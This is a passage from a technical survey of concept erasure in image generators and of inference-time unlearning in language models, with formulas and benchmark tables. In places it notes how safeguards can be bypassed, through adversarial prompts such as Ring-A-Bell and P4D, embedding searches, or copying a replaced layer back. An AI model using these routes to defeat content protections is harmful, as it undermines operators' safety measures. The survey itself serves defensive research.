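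Closed-form edits have the same problem over longer sequences. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities one after another, replacing each with "person". The table gives the share of pictures in which a vision-language model recognised the erased celebrities, the same share for 100 others that the generator was meant to keep, and the CLIP score on COCO captions. SPEED is a closed-form method that, like double projection, restricts its changes to directions roughly at right angles to the kept concepts. CEASE is Wu and colleagues' method.

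| Method | Erased, v1.4 | Kept, v1.4 | CLIP, v1.4 | Erased, v2.1 | Kept, v2.1 | CLIP, v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 | 88.8% | 75.6% | 26.32 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 21.96 | 62.0% | 41.8% | 23.43 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.15 | 47.0% | 68.2% | 26.11 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 | 12.2% | 72.0% | 26.12 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 | 34.2% | 69.6% | 26.14 |

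After this longer sequence of edits, Stable Diffusion v1.4 edited with UCE produces noise for every prompt. In 2023, UCE had erased 100 artists in a single edit and lowered the CLIP score by about one point, though that edit had 900 artists on its keep list. Lee and colleagues' remedy also failed over the longer sequence, and none of the celebrities it was meant to preserve were recognisable at the end.

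Wu and colleagues trace the damage to two sources. An edit that redirects one token has the form $\Delta_i = \alpha_i \beta_i^{T}$, which shifts the output for a prompt vector $q$ in the direction $\alpha_i$ by an amount that depends on $\beta_i^{T} q$. If 100 edits each shift the output for an unrelated prompt by 0.05, the total shift is 0.5 when the individual shifts are all at right angles to each other and 5 when they all point the same way. Edits that redirect different celebrities' names to "person" are likely to shift the output in similar directions.

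The other source is the shared replacement, which is not on the keep list either. In the worked example, the edited matrix maps the replacement, (0, 1), to (0.75, 0.25), which is closer to the erased concept's original output than to the replacement's. If the next request sends another concept to the same replacement, that concept ends up there too.

CEASE adds two conditions to SPEED, one for each source. The first requires every edit to leave the replacement unchanged. The second applies when earlier edits interfere with the current target, and removes the main directions of those edits from the new one. The first condition alone raises SPEED's CLIP score on v1.4 from 22.14 to 26.23, and adding the second raises it to 26.24. Each request takes about 13 seconds.

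The advantage depends on the model. On v2.1, which has a different text encoder, SPEED erased the targeted celebrities more thoroughly than CEASE and kept slightly more of the other celebrities recognisable. CEASE's pictures stayed closer to the originals, but when asked for an erased celebrity, it still produced a picture of that person a third of the time. The theory doesn't fully predict the damage. On unrelated captions, the measured interference was slightly lower for UCE than for CEASE, although UCE's pictures were far worse. This may be partly because the measurement covers only the value matrices, while UCE also changes the keys.

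An operator who still has the original weights can avoid much of this by editing them afresh for the complete list of concepts at every request. This takes a lot of compute with fine-tuning, but less than a minute with UCE. The limit is then the number of concepts that one joint edit can handle. Successive editing remains a problem for anyone who receives only the edited model.

### Weight edits under the four tests

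All of these methods change the base weights, so recovering the original generator requires a copy of it or a record of the change. Every prompt passes through the edited matrices, so the outputs for harmless prompts can change too. But generation takes no longer than before, and users who download the model cannot simply switch the protection off. Gandikota et al. and Kong and Chaudhuri both cite the difficulty of removing the protection as a reason to prefer edits to filters. Users can still search for an embedding that brings a removed concept back.

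UCE, double projection and CEASE need no training, only lists of words, but the choice of words strongly affects the result. ESD and MACE both need a short training run for each concept, and MACE then merges the results.

An operator has to edit each generator separately, but the procedure transfers between models more easily than the edit does. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, UCE suits any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, and on FLUX it was applied to the embedding layers instead. Zhang and colleagues left ESD out of their FLUX tests because it works on noise estimates, which a flow-matching model does not make. *FlowErase-RL*, a paper on flow-matching models, nevertheless lists ESD among its baselines, so it may be possible to adapt ESD to such models.

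An operator can withdraw a single request by solving for the edit again from the original weights without that request. This is harder after successive edits, because each edit depends on the matrix produced by the earlier ones. Operators can also add another safeguard, such as SafeRedir, to an edited model.

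## Adapters and feature switches inside the network

A closed-form edit that redirects one concept changes a weight matrix by the outer product of two vectors, and after many edits these changes interfere with each other. An adapter can add the same kind of change without altering the original matrix, so the operator can adjust the adapter's strength for each prompt or remove it. Other modules act on the activations passed between layers, so they can target a single face in a picture or a single learned feature.

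### SPM: two vectors for each layer

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, introduced an adapter called SPM, short for "semi-permeable membrane". Take a layer of the denoising network that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. SPM adds one term to the output:

$$y = Wx + (v_{reg}^{T}\,x)\,v_{sig}$$

The bracket is a number that measures how far the input points along $v_{reg}$. The output shifts by that number times $v_{sig}$. With $v_{reg} = (1, 0)$ and $v_{sig} = (0, -2)$, the input (0.9, 0.2) shifts the output by (0, −1.8), but the input (0.1, 0.9) shifts it by only (0, −0.2). Training has to find vectors that respond to a chosen concept, such as Snoopy, and to little else. Together, the vectors for one concept add 0.05% to the generator's size.

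The erasing part of the training works like ESD, but with a replacement concept $a$ where ESD has the empty prompt. If $\epsilon_0$ is the estimate without the adapter and $\epsilon_M$ the estimate with it, the loss for a target $c$ is

$$L_{era} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon_M(z_t, t, c) - \bigl(\epsilon_0(z_t, t, a) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_0(z_t, t, a)]\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2\,\right]$$

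Unlike ESD, SPM also has a term that anchors other concepts. It penalises any difference the adapter makes to the noise estimates for their text embeddings $c'$:

$$L_{anc} = \mathbb{E}_{c'}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_M(z_t, t, c') - \epsilon_0(z_t, t, c') \rVert^2\,\right], \qquad P(c') \propto \bigl(1 - |\cos(c', c)|\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

The program samples these embeddings directly from the text encoder's space, so nobody has to collect prompts or images. It samples embeddings far from the target more often. With $\alpha = 1$, an embedding with a similarity of 0.2 to the target is four times as likely to be drawn as one with a similarity of 0.8. This lets synonyms of the target change along with it, but gives the least protection to closely related concepts that the operator may want to keep.

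When someone uses the generator, the program multiplies the added term by a factor $r$ that depends on the prompt $p$:

$$r(p) = \max\bigl(\text{CLIP similarity of } p \text{ and } c,\;\; \text{share of the tokens of } c \text{ that occur in } p\bigr)$$

CLIP alone gives only 0.46 for a prompt about a swirling night sky in the style of Van Gogh, but the prompt contains both tokens of the name, so $r$ is 1. The rule can misfire when an unrelated prompt shares a word with the name. CLIP's tokenizer ignores capital letters, so "a white van in a car park" contains one of the two tokens in "Van Gogh" and gets a factor of at least 0.5. The factor also scales the correction continuously, so a prompt with a similarity of 0.2 still receives a fifth of it.

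### Combining adapters and moving them

Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and measured how much pictures of other things changed. They then added adapters for Mickey and Spongebob. The table gives the FID between pictures from the original generator and pictures from the protected one, so a lower value means less change.

| Kept concept | ESD, one erased | SPM, one erased | ESD, three erased | SPM, three erased |
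|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey | 129.1 | 28.4 | – | – |
| Spongebob | 113.9 | 30.8 | – | – |
| Pikachu | 72.2 | 18.6 | 137.2 | 33.2 |
| Dog | 45.9 | 10.1 | 50.8 | 14.7 |
| Legislator | 55.2 | 7.4 | 74.0 | 20.7 |

SPM changes all of these concepts far less than ESD does. The other cartoon characters, which are closest to Snoopy in CLIP's text embeddings, change the most, as expected from how SPM samples its anchors. Separate adapters also interfere with each other somewhat, since adding two more nearly triples the change to pictures of legislators. FID on COCO captions barely reflects these changes, rising from 13.24 to 13.26.

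SPM also changes pictures of the erased concept less than ESD does. CLIP matched 20% of the pictures requested as Snoopy to the replacement concept after SPM, compared with 78% after ESD. Lyu and colleagues consider SPM's erasure sufficient because Snoopy is no longer visible in their examples. When used to erase nudity, SPM reduced the number of exposed body parts in pictures from the I2P prompts by 85%.

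They then attached adapters trained on v1.4 to v1.5 and to three popular community models, Chilloutmix, RealisticVision and Dreamshaper. The published pictures show the characters gone and other content intact, but the main paper gives no measurements for the transfer. All these models descend from Stable Diffusion v1, so their layers have the same shapes. SafeRedir also transfers only between models with matching layer shapes, so a generator with layers of other sizes needs new vectors.

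SPM takes 1.2 GPU-hours to train each concept, against 0.7 for ESD, but ESD has to repeat the training for every generator. Twenty concepts on five related generators therefore take 24 GPU-hours with SPM and 70 with ESD. But each SPM adapter adds 0.15 seconds to a picture that otherwise takes three seconds to generate, so twenty adapters double the generation time. After about 55,000 pictures, the added generation time equals the 46 hours saved in training.

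An operator could avoid the delay by permanently adding the product $v_{sig}v_{reg}^{T}$ to $W$. SPM would then be an ordinary weight edit. The model would run as fast as the original and the edit would be harder to remove, but it would have the same strength for every prompt.

### GLoCE: changing one face and leaving the other

SPM sets the factor $r$ once for the whole prompt, which is awkward if only Musk should be removed from "A portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried". *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025) introduces GLoCE, a module for such cases. It sits at the output of layers in the denoiser and treats each location in the image separately.

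The operator generates a few pictures of the target and a few of a replacement, such as "a person", and records the activations. Even a few pictures supply thousands of vectors, because each has many locations and passes through many denoising steps. The program computes the average vector for the target, $\mu_{tar}$, and for the replacement, $\mu_{map}$. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. The columns of $V_{tar}$ are the main directions for the target (16 in the celebrity tests), and those of $V_{map}$ are the main directions for the replacement (2). The new vector for a location is

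$$x' = \eta\left[\mu_{map} + V_{map}V_{map}^{T}\,(I - V_{tar}V_{tar}^{T})\,(x - \mu_{tar})\right]$$

From right to left, the formula subtracts the target's average, removes the target's main directions, keeps only what lies along the replacement's main directions, and adds the replacement's average. The setting $\eta$ controls the strength.

Applied everywhere, this would also damage Amanda Seyfried. A gate therefore decides at each location how much of the new vector to use:

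$$s(x) = \sigma\bigl(\kappa\,(\lVert V^{T}(x - \beta)\rVert^2 - h)\bigr), \qquad x \leftarrow (1 - s)\,x + s\,x'$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\beta$ is the average vector for "a celebrity" and $V$ contains the main direction in which Musk differs from that average. To set the threshold $h$, the program records the highest value of $\lVert V^{T}(x - \beta)\rVert^2$ in the activations of each celebrity who resembles the target but should be kept. The threshold is the mean of these values plus a multiple of their variance. If the mean is 4, the variance is 0.4 and the multiple is 2.5 (the one used for celebrities), then $h = 5$. The steepness $\kappa$ is so large that the gate is 99% open when $\lVert V^{T}(x - \beta)\rVert^2$ reaches 5.0025, so in practice it is either open or shut.

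GLoCE uses no gradient descent, so it is strictly training-free, but the operator has to choose the ranks, the strength and the threshold's multiple for each kind of concept.

The main test used prompts that name both an erased celebrity and one to keep. Lee, Lim and Chun selected prompts for which a celebrity detector's confidence was at least 99% before the erasure. The table gives the share of faces that the detector still recognised.

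| Method | Musk erased: Musk | Musk erased: companion | 50 erased: target | 50 erased: companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.7% | 39.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| UCE | 2.0% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| MACE | 0.0% | 70.7% | 9.5% | 81.8% |
| GLoCE | 0.7% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 95.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from the gate. Removing it reduced recognition of the companions after fifty erasures from 95.2% to 74.8%. The projections matter much less. When the team left out both sets of main directions and relied on the averages, the detector recognised 3.0% of the targets and 95.7% of the companions.

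GLoCE also does well on content without a fixed place in the image, such as nudity. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 8 exposed body parts in GLoCE's images, compared with 743 for the unprotected generator and 111 for MACE. None of the Ring-A-Bell attacks brought nudity back, but 39.4% of the UnlearnDiffAtk attacks did. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 31.34 to 30.95.

### SAeUron: suppressing learned features

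GLoCE computes new directions for every target. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) instead learns many directions in advance and then identifies which ones belong to the target. It does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features.

The vector $x$ for one location has 1,280 numbers, and the autoencoder has 20,480 features to describe it:

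$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{enc}(x - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the 32 largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise. Nobody labels the features, but those most closely tied to dogs respond to things like ears and paws. An operator can highlight where a feature is active in a picture to check what it represents before switching it off.

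Cywiński and Deja found where to place the autoencoders by disabling the denoiser's cross-attention blocks one by one. Disabling one block removed almost all of the style from the picture, and disabling another did the most damage to objects. Each of these two blocks has its own autoencoder.

To find the features for a concept, the program runs the generator on prompts with the concept, $D_c$, and on prompts without it, $D_{\neg c}$. If $\mu_i(D)$ is the average activation of feature $i$ at a given denoising step, its score is

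$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})}$$

Suppose one feature accounts for 6% of all activation on dog prompts and 0.1% on the others. Its score is the difference between the two, 0.059. A feature for fur that accounts for 5% and 4% scores only 0.01, so the program doesn't select it, and the model can still generate cats with fur. The program selects only the features with the very highest scores. For a style it selects one feature at each step, and for an object it selects 1.9 on average.

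During sampling, the program changes a selected feature's activation $f_i$ only where it exceeds the feature's average:

$$f_i \leftarrow m\,\mu_i(D_c)\,f_i, \qquad m < 0$$

With $f_i = 2$, $\mu_i(D_c) = 1.5$ and $m = -1$, the new value is −3. Because this value is negative, SAeUron pushes the picture away from the concept instead of just setting the feature to zero. Setting $m = -1$ works for all styles, but Cywiński and Deja had to tune $m$ for each object, with values from −1 to −30.

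The autoencoder misses 18% to 20% of the variation in the activations. SAeUron adds the missing part back after it changes the selected features, so the vector at any location where none of those features is active stays the same.

The main test was UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 kinds of object. Its base model is Stable Diffusion v1.5, which the benchmark's developers fine-tuned on these concepts. "Removed" is the forgetting rate. SalUn fine-tunes only the weights most relevant to the target.

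| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SPM | 60.9% | 92.4% | 84.3% | 71.3% | 90.8% | 81.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

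SAeUron is the best choice for erasing styles. For objects, SalUn removes more of the target than SAeUron and preserves slightly more of the other content. The benchmark also confirms that SPM preserves other content well but often fails to erase the target.

SAeUron works almost as well when it blocks more styles. With 49 of the 50 blocked at once, it removed 99.3% of them, and the classifier still recognised the remaining style in 96.7% of pictures. But the autoencoder had seen all 50 styles in training. When Cywiński and Deja trained it on only 25, SAeUron removed 99.8% of those styles and 51.0% of the others.

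### What an autoencoder costs

For nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained another autoencoder, this time on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used 30,000 COCO captions and added the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" so that it would learn the relevant features. It reduced the count of exposed body parts on I2P from 743 to 18, while GLoCE reduced it to 8.

Training the autoencoders for UnlearnCanvas required activations from 81,600 prompts. With 50 denoising steps and 256 locations per step, each block produced about a billion vectors, or 2.7 terabytes at 16 bits per number. Training on one RTX A5000 graphics card took 27 hours and 40 minutes for the object block and 59 hours for the style block, and the generator also had to run on all those prompts. The trained autoencoders take up only 0.2 GB, and removing another concept they already cover requires no more training.

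The autoencoder method requires tuning. *SAEmnesia* (2025) attributes this to the lack of labels, which lets the autoencoder spread one concept over several features. It labels the concepts during training and ties each to a single feature, and reports that this cuts the search for settings by 96.67%. But someone has to choose the concepts before training starts.

### BLOCK: a transcoder in place of a layer

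SAeUron's autoencoder reproduces its own input, so the generator works just as well without it. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to compute a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* introduced BLOCK, which replaces layers with transcoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two sizes of the autoregressive generator Infinity.

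BLOCK puts a transcoder at the layer that converts the text encoder's output into vectors of the size the generator uses, instead of searching for a block that specialises in styles or objects. All these generators have such a layer, and the text has to pass through it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also have a second route, in which a small network uses a summary of the whole prompt to adjust every layer of the generator, so BLOCK needs a transcoder there too.

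Training proceeds without generating any pictures. The program sends prompts through the text encoder and the original layer and records what goes in and what comes out. The transcoder learns to match these pairs with 32 active features at a time:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each feature $i$ contributes one column $w_i$ of $W_{dec}$, multiplied by its activation. To erase Van Gogh, the program finds the 32 features that are active for each token of the name and pairs them with the 32 features for an empty token. It then overwrites the columns:

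$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{z_{\varnothing}}{z_i}\,w_{\pi(i)}$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the partner of feature $i$, and $z_i$ and $z_{\varnothing}$ are the activations of the two. If a feature for "Gogh" has an activation of 2.0 and its partner has 3.0, the new column is 1.5 times the partner's column. The product is $2.0 \times 1.5 = 3.0$ times that column, exactly what the empty token would have contributed.

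As with double projection, the match is exact only for the vectors used in the calculation, and "Gogh" has different activations in other sentences. The published formula also overwrites every feature active for the name, whereas SAeUron's scoring leaves features shared with other concepts unchanged.

The BLOCK team tested ten styles and the twenty objects from UnlearnCanvas. The table gives the share of pictures in which a vision-language model still recognised the erased concept, with the unedited generators for comparison.

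| Generator | Styles, unedited | UCE | BLOCK | Objects, unedited | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1% | 38.2% | 30.4% | 94.3% | 15.6% | 32.0% |
| FLUX | 31.8% | 32.6% | 11.4% | 95.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8% | 31.4% | 13.2% | 95.6% | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2% | 23.3% | 14.6% | 96.4% | 24.7% | 9.8% |

The column for unedited generators matters because the BLOCK paper reports these results as removal rates, which also count failures that would happen without an edit. UCE has a 67% removal rate for styles on FLUX, but unedited FLUX fails to produce the requested style about as often. BLOCK erases more than UCE everywhere except for objects on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where nearly a third of requests still succeed. It preserves other objects much better there, at 93.0% against UCE's 82.2%.

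BLOCK gives the same result whether requests arrive together or one at a time, since each request overwrites its own set of columns. Like SAeUron, it depends on what the training covered. A transcoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on five styles left the other five recognisable in 47% of pictures. BLOCK protects only partially against deliberate attacks. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts from 58.1% to 25.2% and that of P4D prompts from 67.3% to 35.6%.

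The transcoders take 101 minutes to train for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 90 for FLUX and 11 to 13 for the Infinity models, on a faster graphics card than the one used for SAeUron. Erasing a concept then takes about a second, and each picture takes up to 0.6 seconds longer to generate.

### What a new architecture breaks

Stable Diffusion v1 and v2 use a U-Net denoiser, which shrinks the picture and enlarges it again in a fixed series of blocks. The text encoder computes the embedding once, and every cross-attention layer receives the same vectors. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, text and picture pass through the same transformer layers, and each layer changes both, so a method cannot rely on a word having the same vector throughout the network.

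This affected LOCOEDIT, a closed-form method that edits only the cross-attention layers most responsible for a concept. Its procedure for finding those layers relies on a fixed text embedding, so the BLOCK team had to use a cruder test instead, disabling three layers at a time and measuring how far the CLIP score fell. The most influential layers were 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 but 1 to 3 in FLUX, so even two transformers of the same general design need separate searches.

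SAeUron's two blocks belong to the U-Net and have no counterpart in a transformer, so an operator has to find a new place to apply it and train a new autoencoder. Both SAeUron and GLoCE can still be applied to transformers. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the BLOCK team still recognised the erased style in 33.5% of pictures with SAeUron and 41.7% with GLoCE, and the erased object in 35.6% and 38.2%. BLOCK's own figures, 30.4% and 32.0%, are only a little better than SAeUron's. A competitor reran the two methods, and earlier tests used other concepts and classifiers, but neither method came close to its results on the older generators. Lee, Lim and Chun had also tried GLoCE on Stable Diffusion 3, and they show example pictures in which only the target's face changes.

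Infinity does not generate images by removing noise, so SPM's loss, which compares noise estimates, would need a new form. SAeUron's scores are specific to each denoising step, so it would need another way to divide up Infinity's generation process.

The measuring tools can fail too. UnlearnCanvas comes with a style classifier trained on the output of Stable Diffusion v1.5. On images from the four newer generators, its style accuracy was between 2% and 6%, although it still recognised objects. Using it would have shown nearly perfect style removal even with no intervention. The BLOCK team switched to a vision-language model, LLaVA, and checked it against two human raters. The raters agreed with each other on 89 of 100 pictures, and LLaVA matched them on 84 of those.

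### The four modules under the four tests

| | SPM | GLoCE | SAeUron | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | One or two layers replaced |
| Training | One adapter per concept | None, only a few pictures per concept | One autoencoder per block | One transcoder per replaced layer |
| Move to another generator | As it is, among relatives of v1.4 | New pictures and statistics | New autoencoder | New transcoder |
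| Detach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by restoring the original layer |
| Combine concepts | Adapters add up, with some interference | Yes, tested with 50 celebrities | Yes, tested with 49 styles | Yes, tested with ten concepts |

Pictures can change even when the base weights do not. GLoCE and SAeUron come closest to leaving pictures unchanged, because both leave a location practically untouched when they detect nothing there. SPM adds at least a small term unless the prompt has no similarity to the target. BLOCK replaces a layer with a transcoder that only approximates it, so every picture changes slightly, even before anyone erases a concept.

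SPM is the only one of the four methods whose finished modules have been shown to transfer between generators, but it needs a training run for every concept. SAeUron and BLOCK need more work up front for each generator and almost none for each further concept, which suits a company that runs one model and receives many requests.

BLOCK replaces a layer of the generator with a transcoder, so deleting the transcoder stops the generator from working, whereas deleting SAeUron's autoencoder restores the original model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* presents BLOCK as impossible to remove, even for someone who holds the weights. But the original layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity are public, so a user can copy the replaced layer back in. The claim holds better if the developer installs the transcoder before the first release and never publishes the layer it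 replaced.

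## Making a language model withhold knowledge without changing its weights

A language model writes text one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. During training it can learn a private person's biography, whole passages of a novel or instructions for a cyberattack. An operator who wants the model to withhold such content can fine-tune it, or leave the weights unchanged and act on the prompt, the activations or the finished answer, much as with image generators.

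Researchers mostly test such methods on three benchmarks:

- TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10%, which means 2, 10 or 20 authors.
- MUSE uses real news articles and books, and checks both for verbatim passages and for knowledge of their content.
- WMDP contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each has four options, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25%.

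TOFU uses fictional authors, so no model can have learned about them elsewhere. Researchers can fine-tune a second model on all the authors except those to be withheld, to see how a model behaves when it has never seen them.

### Instructions and filters

In 2023, Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju proposed in-context unlearning for classification tasks. The operator puts a few labelled examples in front of the user's text to steer the model's answer without further training.

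In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) compared even simpler methods, which they called "guardrails", with published results for fine-tuning. These were instructions in the prompt and filters on the input or output. The first test used 300 questions about Harry Potter, with GPT-4 rating how much familiarity with the books each answer showed. Telling Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to answer as if it had never known the series halved its score. Fine-tuning the same model for 20 steps lowered the score further. Larger models followed the instruction more closely, and GPT-4 with the instruction showed less familiarity than any of the fine-tuned models.

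The instruction also affected unrelated tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, while fine-tuning lowered it only to 55.7%.

On TOFU, an instruction didn't change the answers, but filtering the output worked very well. A plain search for the forgotten authors' names blocked between 92% and 100% of the answers it should have blocked and let through every answer about the other authors. The search did this well largely because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. When Llama-2-7B had to judge whether an answer mentioned one of ten forgotten authors, it let through only 9.9% of the correct answers about the others. Training a small classifier on top of Llama-2-7B raised this to 99%.

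WMDP's answers are single letters, with no content for an output filter to check, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. They used Llama-2-7B to classify whether each question would suit a general college exam. If it would not, they instructed the main model to give a random incorrect answer. In the table below, RMU is the fine-tuning method that WMDP's developers proposed, and MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

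| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% |
| Instruction | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 46.1% |
| Input filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% |

Thaker and colleagues conclude that guardrails can achieve results comparable to fine-tuning. This held for TOFU and for chemistry, where RMU had no effect. In biology, the filter removed about 42% of the model's advantage over guessing, compared with 84% for RMU.

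### What the tests can tell apart

Guardrails may be enough if users see only the outputs, because once the outputs no longer contain the forgotten content, it makes no difference to users how the operator achieved this. But if a name filter can get a nearly perfect score on an unlearning test, a fine-tuned model with the same score may not have lost the knowledge either, so the test can't distinguish suppression from removal. Thaker and colleagues recommend guardrails as a practical option and also ask for metrics that separate them from fine-tuning.

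TOFU has a stricter test that most guardrails would fail. For each question it computes the truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. If a model gives the wrong answers a probability of 0.02 on average and the correct one 0.20, then $R = 0.1$, and the model evidently knows the answer. A model that never saw the author should have a ratio closer to 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the model trained without the forgotten authors. The resulting p-value is called forget quality. Above 0.05, TOFU counts the two models as indistinguishable.

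A filter that always refuses would be easy to tell apart from a model that never saw the author, because that model would usually make something up. The name filter can't be scored, because it gives any answer containing the author's name a probability of zero. Most of the reworded correct answers contain the name, so the ratio divides by zero.

But the stricter test still examines only the model's outputs, so a guardrail could pass it by imitating a model that never saw the data.

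### ECO: corrupting the prompt's embedding

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduce embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO) in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*. They train a classifier to recognise prompts about content the model should forget, then disturb those prompts' embeddings so that the model answers a garbled version of the question.

TOFU includes a question about how the occupations of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents influenced his life and writing. In the training data, his father is a florist and his mother a game developer. If the operator wants the model to forget him, ECO handles the question in three steps.

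1. The classifier, itself a small language model, estimates the probability that the question concerns a forgotten author. Suppose it returns 0.98. The operator has set a threshold on separate prompts to keep both missed questions and false alarms rare, and 0.98 is above it.

2. In the question's embedding, ECO changes only the first number of each token's vector, either by adding random noise of strength $\sigma$ or by setting it to zero.

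3. The main model continues from the altered vectors as usual. It should now answer as if it had never read about Al-Kuwaiti, perhaps with an invented profession for each parent.

A question that the classifier rates below the threshold passes through unchanged.

The noise has to be strong enough to hide the answer, but too much of it could produce answers unlike those of a model that never saw the data. Liu and colleagues therefore choose several measures of the output, $m_1, \dots, m_n$, and estimate the value $\hat{v}_i$ that such a model would have on each. The strength should minimise the average gap:

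$$d(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \left|\,m_i(\sigma) - \hat{v}_i\,\right|$$

They don't compute gradients through the language model. They run it with slightly more and slightly less noise and see which is better:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma + \mu) - d(\sigma - \mu)}{2\mu}$$

For example, let the current strength be 10 and $\mu = 1$. If the gap is 0.30 at a strength of 9 and 0.20 at 11, the fraction is −0.05. With a step size $\eta$ of 20, the strength rises from 10 to 11.

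The estimates $\hat{v}_i$ are the weak point of this procedure because they describe a model that nobody has. For multiple-choice questions, Liu and colleagues use the accuracy of random guessing. If no estimate is available, the operator has to set the strength by hand.

The computation needed to set up ECO hardly depends on the size of the language model because ECO never updates the model's weights. It needs only a classifier, which stays the same size whatever model it protects, and one learned number, the strength of the noise. Tuning the strength requires running the language model, which takes longer for a larger one. But Liu and colleagues tuned it for WMDP once, using 100 synthetic questions and a model with 7 billion parameters, and reused it on 100 models with up to 236 billion parameters.

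On DeepSeek-V2-Chat, the largest model, accuracy on WMDP fell from 76.5% to 23.2% in biology, from 57.4% to 27.0% in chemistry and from 48.9% to 23.8% in cybersecurity. MMLU stayed at 74.7%. The classifier also separated closely related subjects. When law was the subject to be withheld, Zephyr-7B, a smaller open model, kept its accuracy of 74.1% in jurisprudence, while RMU lowered it to 37.0%. The low scores don't show that a model has lost specific knowledge, since a model that can't make sense of a question will also guess.

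On TOFU, ECO with zeroed entries reached a forget quality close to 1 for all three sizes of forget set, on both models tested, with no loss on other questions. This shows that a guardrail can pass TOFU's strict test without changing any weights. However, the classifier had an easy task because it was trained on all the questions to forget and didn't have to recognise new ones.

In a later comparison using newer models and different measures, the developers of GUARD-IT, a competing method, found much weaker forgetting with ECO.

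### GUARD-IT: steering with averages

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) change the model's activations and leave the prompt as it is in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. In a language model, each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds its result to it. At one layer, their method, GUARD-IT, turns this vector away from the direction typical of the text to be forgotten.

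The preparation takes two steps.

1. A sentence encoder, a separate network with 22 million parameters, turns each document to forget into a vector. A clustering algorithm groups similar documents, and the program chooses the number of groups that separates them best. It chose two groups for TOFU's split with two authors and ten for the one with ten.

2. The language model reads the documents in each group. The program records the residual stream at the chosen layer and averages it over tokens and documents, which gives one steering vector $\bar{h}_k$ per group. The documents to keep give a single average, $\bar{h}_r$.

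Both steps use only forward passes through the networks, so they need no gradients or training. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ten authors to forget, the preparation took 10.6 minutes, compared with a median of 85 minutes for the methods that require training.

When a user asks something, the sentence encoder also turns the question into a vector. The gate compares it with the centre of each group and activates every group with a cosine similarity of at least 0.55. If there is none, the model runs unchanged. Otherwise the program averages the steering vectors of the active groups to get $p$ and removes the part that $p$ shares with the text to keep:

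$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot \bar{h}_r}{\lVert \bar{h}_r \rVert^2}\,\bar{h}_r$$

It then stretches or shrinks $v$ to the typical length of an activation, which gives $\hat{v}$, and applies it to the residual stream $h$:

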